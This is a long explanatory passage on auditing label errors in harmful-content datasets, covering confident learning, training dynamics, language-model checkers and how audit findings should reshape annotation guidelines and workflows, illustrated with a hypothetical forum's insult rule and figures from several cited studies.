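The threshold for "harmful" is the classifier's average probability of "harmful" over the three comments with that label, (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.46) / 3 = 0.52. The threshold for "harmless", calculated the same way, is (0.35 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.65. "He called me an idiot" is labeled "harmful" but reaches only the threshold for "harmless", and "Read the rules, clown" is labeled "harmless" but reaches only the threshold for "harmful", so both labels are suspect. "Only an idiot would believe that" reaches neither threshold, so its label is not flagged. A simpler tool that flagged every label with a lower probability than the alternative would have flagged this comment too.

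| | Likely harmful | Likely harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Given label: harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Given label: harmless | 1 | 1 |

Three comments carry the label "harmful", but only two of them are in the table, so the method multiplies that row by 3/2. The estimated number of wrong labels is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Five comments are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows how a borderline comment can inflate the result. The comment "Only an idiot would believe that" adds half an error even though its label does not contradict the rule.

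The auditor can rank the comments by subtracting the probability of the other label from the probability of the given label. This gives −0.60 for "He called me an idiot", −0.30 for "Read the rules, clown" and −0.08 for the borderline comment. The other two score +0.80 or more. A reviewer who starts from the lowest score finds both mistakes first.

Separate thresholds for each label are useful when harmful content is rare, because classifiers then tend to assign low probabilities to the "harmful" label. If comments labelled harmful have an average predicted probability of harm of only 0.40, a comment labelled harmless with a probability of 0.45 can still be flagged as a possible labelling error.

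Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones, even if the predictions are somewhat inaccurate. One condition is that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on a comment's true category, not on its text. Harmful-content labels often violate this condition. For example, annotators are more likely to mislabel a harmless tweet as offensive if it is in African American English.

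### How many suspects people confirm

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to find suspect labels in ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio, none of them about harmful content. The researchers showed suspect labels to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers said that it applied. On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of these labels were wrong. The researchers estimate that 3.3% of all the labels are wrong, which is a lower limit because nobody checked the labels that the method did not flag.

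The researchers defined "wrong" broadly. Of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, the method flagged 1,310, and the researchers counted 725 of these (55%) as errors. But in 552 of the 725, no answer had a majority. The workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 13% of those flagged. Many of the 552 may be mixed reviews, which an error audit would treat as borderline.

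### Label errors in safety datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for wrong labels in data used to train harmless language models. They built 11 datasets from online comments and chatbot conversations. Without training a classifier, their tool uses an existing language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then checks whether the text has the same label as its neighbours, the texts with the most similar numbers. If a comment labelled "non-toxic" has mostly "toxic" neighbours, its label is suspect. The tool also uses the patterns of agreement among neighbours to estimate how many labels to flag.

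The tool flagged an average of 6.16% of labels, from 2.2% for obscenity in online comments to 15.1% for a set of chatbot conversations. These figures are estimates, and people checked only a sample from one dataset.

The two highest rates, 15.1% and 12.4%, come from datasets that Zhu and colleagues had converted to a different format. In the first, annotators had compared two conversations and chosen the less harmful one. The researchers labelled that conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", although both could be harmful. In the second, they split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole, so a harmless opening exchange could be labelled "harmful". The original annotators did nothing wrong in either case. Without these two datasets, the average rate is 4.5%.

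For the human check, Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which has about two million online comments. In-house annotators found 604 wrong labels, 415 of them among the flagged comments, so the tool detected 69% of the errors in the sample.

That figure applies only to a sample in which half the comments were flagged. The tool flagged 4.82% of the whole dataset, so the sample underrepresents unflagged comments.

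| | Per 100,000 comments | Share judged wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,820 | 41.5% | about 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 95,180 | 18.9% | about 18,000 |

With this weighting, the tool found only about 10% of the errors. It flagged so few comments that it could hardly have found many more, but an auditor who relabelled every flagged comment whose label was confirmed to be wrong would still leave about 90% of the disputed labels in place.

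Some of those 20,000 labels may not be mistakes. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if roughly 30% of its original raters had found it toxic, so a comment that two of three raters considered harmless could be labelled toxic. An in-house annotator who calls it non-toxic may be rejecting the 30% cut-off rather than correcting a mistake.

The paper also estimates that the tool saves about 90% of the work of finding toxic comments labelled non-toxic, assuming that these make up 3% of all comments. The in-house annotators rejected many more unflagged labels than that assumption would suggest, though the paper does not report how many of these were on toxic comments labelled non-toxic. A reviewer looking for wrong labels of either kind finds about twice as many per hour among flagged comments as among unflagged ones, which would save roughly half the work.

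### Replacing labels automatically

Developers can let the tool switch every suspect label without a human check. In the 1,000 flagged Civil Comments, this would have corrected 415 labels and spoiled 585, according to the in-house annotators. The tool was much less reliable when it suggested changing a label to "toxic". The annotators agreed with 342 of those 903 suggestions (38%), compared with 73 of the 97 suggested changes to "non-toxic" (75%).

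Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that classifiers trained on the switched labels scored higher. On the 2,000 comments from the human check, one classifier's F1 score rose from 47 to 54 out of 100, and another's rose from 41 to 55.

F1 can rise even when labels get worse. On the flagged comments, the original labels match the annotators' in 585 cases and the switched labels in 415. But when scored against the annotators' labels, the original labels have an F1 of only 0.10, while the switched labels have 0.54. This is because F1 does not count harmless comments that are correctly labelled, and the original labels had 561 of these. The classifiers' higher scores may therefore come largely from classifying more comments as toxic.

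### Training dynamics

Confident learning looks at one prediction per comment. Training-dynamics methods follow the predictions while a classifier is still learning. A classifier normally goes through its training data several times, and after each pass the researcher records the probability that it gives to the comment's assigned label. With *p*<sub>e</sub> for the probability after pass *e*, and *E* passes in all, the two main measures are

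mean = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>E</sub>) / *E*

variability = √( [(*p*<sub>1</sub> − mean)² + … + (*p*<sub>E</sub> − mean)²] / *E* )

Three of the forum's comments, all labelled "harmful", might look like this over four passes.

| Comment | Probability of "harmful" after each pass | Mean | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
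| "He called me an idiot" | 0.20, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "Only an idiot would believe that" | 0.30, 0.70, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The classifier learns the label of "You are an idiot" easily. It never learns the label of "He called me an idiot", which suggests that the label is a mistake, and its predictions for the borderline comment fluctuate. If real data behaved like this, an auditor could use the two numbers to separate annotator faults from borderline cases.

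Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this on their sentence-inference labels, counting a label as an error if the annotators who gave it had later rejected it. Each method ranked all 878 labels by how likely they were to be wrong, and the table shows how many of its top 100 were errors.

| Ranking method | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Lowest mean during training | 24 |
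| Highest variability during training | 23 |
| GPT-4's rating of the annotators' explanations | 46 |
| Fewest annotators (of four) choosing the label | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

Training dynamics did only a little better than chance. High variability indicated errors almost as often as a low mean did, so it was not a sign that a label was merely debatable. The classifier was small and had few training examples, and a larger dataset might better separate wrong labels from debatable ones. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares training dynamics with confident learning on three larger or differently built Russian datasets, for tasks such as recognising emotions.

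Training dynamics were more useful when combined with the annotators' votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many annotators had chosen them, then broke ties with the mean from training. This combination had an average precision of 50.4, compared with 40.8 for votes alone and 22.8 for training dynamics alone. A score of 100 would mean that every error ranked above every valid label. The combination also scored higher than ranking by the other annotators' approvals, which scored 46.5 and required a second round of work.

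### Language models as checkers

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that language models can identify wrong labels with high precision, far better than an older kind of text classifier. A model trained on a great deal of text can recognise unusual wording that is not in the training data of a classifier trained only on the dataset.

GPT-4's result in the table is close to the human annotators', but it had an advantage over the training-dynamics methods because it could read the annotators' explanations. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect, 46 were errors, at least 43 were valid labels for sentence pairs with several valid labels, and at most 11 were the only valid label for their pair. GPT-4 was good at finding labels that somebody might dispute, but it often could not tell an error from a legitimate minority reading.

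GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may be better at this. Two studies from 2026 compare newer models with human labels for hate speech.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel 7,838 texts about identity groups. Language models had written the texts, and people had already labelled them. GPT-5-mini's label differed from the human label on 1,066 texts (13.6%). In 748 of these, the human label was "non-hate" and the model's was "hate". The reverse happened in 270, and in the remaining 48 the model gave neither label.

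Becker and colleagues treat these disagreements as errors by GPT-5-mini, but they do not report rereading the texts. Some of the 748 may be hate speech that the human annotators missed. Still, there are reasons to suspect GPT-5-mini in many cases. Disagreement was highest, at 28.9%, for texts written by OPT, one of the small older models in the study. The researchers note that small models sometimes produced nonsense, and that responses to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards often contained swearing without being hateful. GPT-5-mini may have mistaken some of that swearing for hate.

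An auditor who used GPT-5-mini's disagreements with the human labels to list possible labeling errors would also find them unevenly distributed across the groups discussed in the texts. The model's F1 against those labels was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. Part of this gap could reflect differences in how common hate speech was in each group of texts.

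In the TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, crowd workers labelled German political comments as anti-immigrant or not, and the researchers took the majority label. An expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, providing a third opinion that helps show who was right.

The expert disagreed with the crowd's label on 14 of the 120 comments. The crowd workers had split their votes on 39 comments, and 11 of the 14 disagreements were among these. The expert therefore rejected 28% of the split labels and 4% of the unanimous ones.

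The language model Qwen3.5 labelled 29 comments differently from the same expert. In 26 of them, the model chose "anti-immigrant" and the expert did not. According to the expert's notes, the model sometimes labelled vague comments as if they were about immigrants, and sometimes treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards people.

Suppose the expert was always right and an auditor reread every comment on which Qwen3.5 and the crowd disagreed. With only two labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the auditor would reread at most 29 + 14 = 43 comments. At most 14 of these, or 33%, would have a wrong crowd label, and the share would be lower if the model and the crowd were ever wrong about the same comment. Rereading the 39 comments with split crowd votes would find 11 of the 14 wrong labels without using a model. The sample is small and relies on one expert,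 but it suggests that auditors who have the individual votes should check them before running a model.

The wording of the prompt also changes which labels a model flags as suspect. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, it labelled 30.2% of about 26,000 comments that way. When they asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, it labelled 21.8% anti-immigrant. People who labelled 5,000 of these comments agreed with 49% of the model's "anti-immigrant" labels from the single question and 61% from the two questions. An auditor using the single question would have had more labels to check, and a larger share of them would have been false alarms.

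### Mistakes that the tool shares

Tools that learn from the dataset's own labels can find a mistake only if most similar comments have the right label. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmless comments like "He called me an idiot", and a classifier has learned to recognise them as a group. The classifier will give each comment a probability of being harmful that is close to the share of the group that annotators labelled harmful.

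| Annotators wrongly labelled as harmful | Classifier's probability of "harmful" | Labels that look suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 | about 0.10 | The 10 wrong labels |
| 90 of the 100 | about 0.90 | The 10 correct labels |

The tool can find the mistakes of 10 annotators, but if nearly all of them misread the rule, it recommends changing the few labels that are right. Checking labels against those of similar comments, as Zhu and colleagues do, has the same weakness because the similar comments are mislabelled too. That method also assumes that similar texts belong in the same category, which is doubtful when a comment reporting an insult uses almost the same words as the insult.

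Disagreements in Yang's audit fit the more favourable case. The classifier had learned from crowd workers' labels, yet when it disagreed with the workers, Yang usually sided with the classifier. This is possible if the workers' mistakes were scattered among similar comments with correct labels. The classifier did better than the workers on long statements but missed some short, obvious abuse containing racial slurs. An auditor who trusted it on those comments would have removed correct labels. Yang attributes these misses to self-censorship in the underlying language model, which gave a euphemism when asked for the most offensive slur against Black people, though that answer does not prove that the model cannot recognise slurs.

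A more powerful classifier is not necessarily better at finding wrong labels. In a study of ten benchmarks, Northcutt and colleagues found that, on images whose labels people had corrected, the models that best matched the original wrong labels did worst against the corrected ones. This is partly because an answer cannot match both labels. But larger models also reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, which suggests that they had learned the annotators' habits more thoroughly.

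A language model that has never seen the dataset's labels does not learn those habits from them, but it has others. For example, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both overflagged comments about border control, so when two models agree that a label is wrong, they may be making the same mistake.

Such mistakes can also favour related classifiers. When Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's labels as the reference for a new dataset, OpenAI's moderation service scored best on every measure, which it had not done on the dataset with human labels. They suggest that the service did well because the labels also came from an OpenAI model.

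Training a classifier on a language model's labels can make the classifier's mistakes harder to spot. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. The range was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's labels. Confident learning puts confident disagreements at the top of its list, so a list based on a classifier trained on a language model's labels would probably begin with more of the classifier's own errors.

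A classifier can also be highly confident about a borderline case. One TikTok comment says that people should be accepted as they are, then adds "Leitkultur", a German term for a dominant culture to which immigrants should adapt, and an emoji that suggests sarcasm. The writer could be mocking the demand for adaptation or mocking tolerance. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all predicted the label for the same reading, with confidence between 0.88 and 0.94, while the crowd's majority label matched the other. Confident learning would probably rank the crowd's label among the most likely errors, although the text supports both readings.

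## How do audit findings change the written guidelines?

If annotators keep disagreeing about the same kind of comment, the guidelines probably need to change, because correcting individual labels won't prevent the same disagreement in the next batch. But many audit findings don't require new wording. When a classifier or an annotator has failed to apply a clear rule, rewriting the rule may only confuse the people who understood it.

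Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a way to decide when to change the guidelines and test it on political texts. For each common kind of disagreement between a language model and the reference labels, they read five to ten examples and choose between four explanations. The model may have ignored a clear rule, or the reference labels may be wrong or inconsistent. The rule may be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory in a way that clearer wording can fix, or the guidelines may lack the criterion needed to decide the case. Tai and Li rewrite a rule only to fix its wording, and only if most of the examples show the same defect. They leave new criteria to experts in the subject, which on a platform means whoever is responsible for the rules.

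### Writing a rule for indirect insults

Suppose an auditor of the forum that bans "insults directed at another user" has collected 20 borderline comments, and eight of them resemble "Only an idiot would believe that". The auditor starts by naming what the eight have in common, for example "an insult to everyone who holds a view, in reply to a user who has just stated it". This name is clumsy, but annotators can apply it. They could not tell from a vaguer name, such as "ambiguous insults", which comments belong.

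The owners then decide whether to allow these comments. Forbidding them closes an easy way around the ban, while permitting them leaves more room for blunt argument. The auditor can report how common the comments are and how annotators have labelled them, but these facts don't determine what the forum should allow. Suppose the owners forbid the comments and add this rule: "Do not insult everyone who holds a view when replying to a user who has just stated it. You may attack the view itself."

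The rule needs examples on both sides of the line. The most useful ones differ from each other in a single respect.

| Comment | In reply to | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot would believe that" | A user who says the Moon landings were fake | Harmful | Insults everyone who holds the user's view |
| "That is an idiotic theory" | The same user | Harmless | Attacks the view |
| "Only an idiot would believe that" | A user who has just made fun of the theory | Harmless | The user does not hold the view |

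Next, two people who did not help write the rule separately label fresh comments. They might disagree about "I believed that too, back when I was an idiot". The writer insults only their past self, but the other user could easily take it personally. If the owners decide to allow the comment, they add it to the examples and run another test with new comments, since this batch has now shaped the rule.

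Tai and Li give a rough guide to the size of such a test. Suppose a new rule corrects *d* of the *n* labels in a category and spoils none. The improvement is *d*/*n* and its standard error is about √*d*/*n*, so the improvement is √*d* standard errors. To have about an 80% chance of detecting it with a conventional significance test, √*d* must be at least 2.8, which means about eight corrected labels. If the problem affects a share *p* of the category, the test therefore needs

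*n* ≈ 8 / *p*

If indirect insults made up 2% of the forum's harmful comments, the owners would need about 400 harmful comments to find eight indirect insults. If one comment in a hundred were harmful, they would have to read about 40,000 random comments. They could work much faster by searching for indirect insults and near misses, and using a smaller random sample to check that the rule has not changed other labels.

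Finally, the dataset's maintainer relabels every comment that the rule affects, in both the training data and the test set. Besides relabelling the eight borderline comments, the maintainer has to search those on which everyone agreed, because annotators may have unanimously passed other indirect insults. The maintainer should record which version of the guidelines each label follows, and rescore the old classifier against the new labels before comparing it with a new one. Annotators who passed an indirect insult before the change made no mistake, so it should not count against them.

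### Missing categories and conflicting rules

Some content has no category of its own in a labelling scheme. In *D-CALM*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) reviewed 100 errors by a classifier that sorted hate speech by its target. The dataset had categories for disabled people, Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, people of colour, women and "Other", but none specifically for racism against Asian people. Annotators had labelled such comments "Other", while the classifier predicted "people of colour".

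The dataset's makers would have to add a category or state which existing one covers Asian people, because more training data would not settle which answer is better. Hassan and Alikhani do not report how many of the 100 errors were of this kind, so it is unclear how much a new category would help. They also found that annotators had given the label "Other" to a comment comparing migrants to animals. The scheme has a category for migrants, so this is an annotator fault and needs only a corrected label.

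A catch-all category needs its own rules too. One of the schemes that Tai and Li audited sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. Under its guidelines, "Other" was for events that fitted nowhere else, and a body found with marks of violence counted as an assassination, even without evidence that the killers had singled out the victim. The language model Llama 3.3 labelled 30% of the "Other" reports as assassinations.

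Tai and Li wrote positive conditions for using "Other" and added the missing requirement to "Assassination". On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, while the average over all 12 categories barely changed. Recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, although that category's entry was unchanged. A test of a revised rule should therefore cover the neighbouring categories. Tai and Li had left the entry alone because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses carried different labels, and new wording would not fix that inconsistency.

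Their other scheme, for politicians' statements about European summits, had two conflicting rules. One treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as neutral description. The other allowed statements about the future to count as claiming or sharing credit. Under the revised rule, such a statement is neutral only if it credits nobody in particular. On new statements, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65, and F1 for neutral description fell slightly.

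The people who wrote the guidelines may not notice what is missing from them. The summit scheme's original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale similar to kappa, after several rounds of training. Tai and Li cite later work in which independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably developed unwritten conventions. This is a good reason to test a new rule on people who took no part in discussing it.

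### A clear rule with an unwanted result

Clear guidelines can also produce labels that the people who wrote them reject. Suppose the forum's owners replace their rule on insults with "No comment may contain the word 'idiot'". Annotators will agree that "He called me an idiot" is harmful, although the owners never meant to punish people for reporting abuse. If the classifier passes the comment, the auditor should record a model fault, because the rule in force supports the label. But the owners should change the rule rather than train the classifier to follow it, which would make the forum worse.

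*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the absurdity doctrine, which lets American courts disregard or modify a provision when applying it would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse. If every annotator had this power, labels would become inconsistent, because people disagree about what is absurd. It is safer for annotators to apply the rule as written and report the bad result to the owners. The owners could then exempt comments that report an insult, and the maintainer could relabel them.

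This fault doesn't show up in agreement scores, since a rule that bans a single word can produce a kappa of 1. If the classifier has learned the rule, there will be no disagreements for an auditor to review either. The owners have to look at users' appeals, and at a sample of labels that everyone agreed on, to find out whether the rule produces the results they want.

### Comparing two wordings of one policy

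A policy is unclear if rephrasing it changes the labels. *CoPE* used this idea to find weak spots in its policies before training its content-labelling model on them.

1. The team drafts a policy and has a language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. The team then lightly corrects the new version.
2. An automated labelling tool built on GPT-4 labels the same texts under each wording.
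3. Reviewers set aside the texts whose labels match and read only the mismatches. For each one, they decide which label follows the policy more faithfully.
4. The team revises the original policy to clarify it and cover the difficult cases, then starts again with a new rewording.

The team stops when the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9. Some labels still depend on the phrasing. For example, if each wording results in 100 flagged texts and 90 texts are flagged under both, F1 is 0.9, but 20 of the 110 texts flagged under either wording have different labels.

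On the forum, a rewording might turn "insults directed at another user" into "abusive remarks aimed at a fellow member". If "Only an idiot would believe that" is labeled harmful under one version and harmless under the other, the owners have found a case that their rule doesn't clearly cover. The labels may also differ because the rewording changed the rule's meaning, so somebody has to read both versions.

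Like an audit that covers only disagreements, the method misses errors when the labels match. If the labelling tool misapplies both wordings in the same way, no reviewer sees the resulting labels. Agreement between wordings also does not show that people would apply the policy consistently.

Writers can also make a policy clearer by narrowing what it bans. The team contrasts a vague ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a precise ban on calls for violence against the members of listed groups. The precise version leaves much less to judgement, but it permits most of the insults that the vague one was presumably meant to stop. This did not matter for training CoPE, because the training policies had to be clear but not necessarily wise. A platform that made the same change, however, would allow more abuse.

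### Refining guidelines while labelling

Human annotators find gaps in the guidelines as they work. Majumdar and colleagues began work on ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, with a pilot in which two of the researchers separately labelled 100 posts. The two reviewed every disagreement together and wrote decision rules for difficult cases, such as artistic nudity and figurative talk of violence. Then they labelled 1,000 random posts and disagreed on 31. They settled 21 of these through discussion, which led to further changes in the guidelines, and a third researcher decided the other 10.

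The two annotators applied the refined guidelines to the three remaining batches, also of 1,000 posts each.

| Batch | Share judged harmful | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts, before the last refinement | 2.7% | 31 |
| Posts similar to ones that Bluesky had labelled | 34.6% | 120 |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 163 |
| Posts from verified organisations | 0% | 0 |

Disagreements rose sharply after the refinement, but the two batches with the most disagreements also contained far more harmful posts, so the rise does not show that the new guidelines were worse. Relative to the number of harmful posts, disagreements fell from more than one per harmful post in the random batch to about one for every three harmful posts in one of these batches and one for every five in the other. This drop may reflect better guidelines, but it may also reflect more flagrant violations,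 which are easier to label than borderline posts, or the practice the annotators had gained. A fair test would have one group of annotators use the old guidelines and another use the new ones to label the same fresh posts.

A third researcher settled all 283 later disagreements. Most of the project's disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. A platform with that many disputes in three categories could learn more by grouping them by pattern, as the forum's auditor did, than by deciding each one separately.

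### Asking experts about disputed cases

Language models can help find the patterns. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool in which GPT-4.1 labels texts and, when it is unsure, drafts a rule of the form "when X, do Y". Another model merges similar drafts, and an expert accepts, edits or ignores the merged rules. On a hate speech dataset, adding one round of these rules raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 0.21 to 0.25, which is still very low. Three users who checked 41 texts found that the tool's descriptions fitted 33 of them. In a survey of ten users, half of them co-authors, four worried that the tool might miss difficult cases.

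A model can draft a clear rule that may not give the answer the experts want. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of finding out what that answer is, using transcripts of mathematics tutoring rather than harmful content. Annotators labelled each tutor's remark with any of 29 teaching moves it contained, such as giving a hint. Two education experts had written early guidelines, then spent six months labelling remarks, discussing disagreements and improving the guidelines.

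The researchers went back to the early version and had six language models use it to label 6,595 new remarks. They picked 120 on which the models disagreed. Without seeing the models' answers, the two experts labelled 60 each and explained their choices, which took each expert about 2.8 hours. Another language model then used the labels and reasons to rewrite the guidelines. To compare versions, the researchers had the six models label 4,032 other remarks under each version, combined the models' answers, and scored them against labels the experts had agreed on.

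| Guidelines | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, checked and edited by experts | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Revised from experts' answers to a model's questions | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The experts spent nearly an hour each checking a model's proposed revisions, and this produced almost no improvement. The measured gain depends on whether the researchers also kept the model's revisions to entries that the experts had not checked. The improvement was much larger when the experts decided real cases. The comparison is not exact, because the experts worked on different categories under different methods, and the researchers allowed more entries to change under some methods than others.

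The result does not mean that three hours of expert work can replace six months, because the experts did the shorter task second and used what they had learned from the longer one. Each estimated spending about 300 hours on the project. The reference labels also date from those six months, and the experts did not revisit agreed labels when they later changed a rule. The six-month version could therefore lose points where its latest rules conflict with older labels.

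Accuracy here measures how well language models apply the guidelines, not how well people would apply them or whether the rules are good. He, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines written to suit models may be harder for people to read. A platform with human moderators would have to test the rewritten guidelines with those moderators before replacing the old ones.

### How detailed should the rules be?

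More detailed guidelines usually make labels more consistent. When O'Herlihy and Català gave their auditing model the full rules of r/AskReddit instead of only the titles, it found far fewer ambiguous cases. He, Nadeem and colleagues had a panel of language models judge 5,000 chatbot scenarios, and rewriting ambiguous rules made the models' judgements significantly more consistent. Consistency helps users, who can see what the rules forbid and can complain if moderators treat two similar posts differently.

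But precise rules can create loopholes. The forum's new rule covers someone who insults everyone who holds a view, so a user might instead write "I won't say what I think of people who believe that". An annotator who has to follow the wording would probably pass the comment, although it is obviously meant as an insult. Under the old, vaguer rule, a moderator could have argued that it was one. The owners can add another clause, but users can look for a way around that too.

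Long rules also burden annotators. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. At 240 words a minute, an annotator would need almost two hours to read Meta's policy once. Many of the rules may seldom matter. About 40% of Bluesky's 177 rules were never cited by either Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.5 to support their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Annotators still have to remember the rare rules, and small clauses are easy to overlook. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation under changing policies, reports that people can easily misjudge an image when a minor clause changes the correct answer.

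He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that legislators may deliberately leave wording vague so that they can agree on a law or let it adapt to circumstances they cannot foresee. They argue that this works only if institutions such as courts can correct bad interpretations. A forum with five moderators who talk every day can probably manage with a looser rule than a platform with thousands of reviewers who never meet.

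A platform can also combine the two approaches. According to *CoPE*, policies for frontline reviewers often say when to send a post to someone else for closer review. The forum could write a detailed rule for indirect insults, which keep coming up, and ask annotators to send more unusual cases to the owners. If the owners see the same unusual case ten times, they can start drafting a rule for it.

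It is hard to know when to stop adding detail to the guidelines. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends revising them until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements between language models. It also advises leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because such a model may be bad at following instructions. A platform's guideline owners might reasonably stop earlier, when the remaining disputes are too rare to justify another paragraph for every annotator to learn.

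### Rewriting the rule to suit the classifier

The easiest way to raise a classifier's score is to change the rule so that its answers become correct. In the forum's test set, permitting indirect insults raises F1 from 0.82 to 0.88, while forbidding them leaves it at 0.82. The classifier gives the same answers under both rules, so a developer who chose the rule with the better score would be changing the policy to fit what the classifier already does.

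Tai and Li warn against revising guidelines just to increase F1. They say a better score, even on new texts, shows only that the model can reproduce the existing labels more easily, not that the new rule is right. The gain also may not carry over to another model. When they revised the summit guidelines to fix errors made by Gemma 4, its F1 for shared credit rose by 0.044, but Llama's fell by 0.029.

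Rewording a rule so that a model applies it more accurately is harmless as long as the rule keeps its meaning. The CoPE team, for example, revised its policies partly to help its labelling tool interpret them. The risk is that the rule itself gets changed to fit a mistake the tool keeps making. If the tool always flags "He called me an idiot", the forum's owners could get rid of the error by deleting the exemption for reported insults, but the flFlags would then be correct only because the rule had changed.

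Guideline owners can avoid fitting the guidelines to the classifier by deciding how disputed comments should be labeled before they see what it does with them. They should also write down a reason that would still make sense if they replaced the classifier, such as "Users should be able to attack a theory without insulting the people who believe it." "The model can't tell the difference" doesn't qualify because it depends on the current classifier, though it may be a good reason to send those comments to a human moderator.

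## How do audit findings change the way labels are produced and checked?

If an audit finds that annotators cannot see the previous comment, or are judging the wrong part of a conversation, the project has to change how they work, because a better rule does not help with these problems. It also has to keep checking their labels, because a change that fixes one kind of mistake can introduce another.

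### Matching the change to the finding

| What the auditor finds | Change to the annotation work |
|---|---|
| Annotators misread the instructions or the task | Retrain them or make the screen clearer |
| Annotators often get one category wrong | Add a second annotator or an expert for that category |
| The label depends on something annotators cannot see | Show more context |
| Annotators guess when nothing settles the case | Add an "unsure" option |
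| Annotators understand the case and validly differ | Store every annotator's label, not only the majority's |

Some DICES raters apparently judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. A clearer screen might grey out the user's message and show the question "Is the highlighted reply safe?" The project could test this by giving the same conversations to two groups of raters, one using the old screen and one using the new screen.

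How much training helps is less clear. Röttger and colleagues tested written guidelines, not training, and Vidgen and colleagues had no untrained annotators for comparison. Training can change labels, though. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows a rise in the estimated prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributes this largely to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples behind the estimates. The rise does not show that the new labels are more accurate. To check whether harmful content has actually increased, a platform can ask the newly trained reviewers to relabel a sample from the previous quarter.

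Having a second annotator label every comment doubles the cost, so it makes sense to start with the comments most likely to be mislabelled. If several annotators have already voted, an expert can start with the split votes, which were much less reliable than unanimous ones in the TikTok study. Platforms also reserve some content for extra or specialist review. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes further investment in the company's multiple-review system, while Meta's most specialised reviewers continue to handle highly sensitive content, such as activism and journalism.

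The evidence for adding context is better. Workers judged African American English tweets less harshly when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect. But annotators may ignore a long thread, so the screen should also include a question they can answer only by reading the thread.

An "unsure" button can stop annotators from guessing, but it also gives them an easy way to skip difficult comments. Annotators who press it should therefore have to give a reason, such as "I need more context" or "The rule doesn't cover this". Project staff can also use these reasons to decide whether to change the screen or the guidelines. If experts find most of the "unsure" comments easy, annotators need more training or are avoiding work.

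Once annotators have labelled an item, storing every label takes almost no extra work and lets an auditor find split votes later. However, the usual three to five votes per item are too few to show how opinion divides between groups.

### Pinterest's expert-labelled reference set

To tell whether a change has improved its labels, a platform needs a stable reference to compare them with. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform uses a "golden set" for this purpose. Subject experts label the content in the set and settle any disagreements. Pinterest then scores both human reviewers and language models against the experts' labels.

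Each label belongs to a fixed version of the policy. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the existing set, and Pinterest counts how many items change labels. If the forum's owners banned indirect insults, they could use this count to see how much more content the new rule would catch before any moderator enforced it. Pinterest then scores its reviewers and models against the new labels only.

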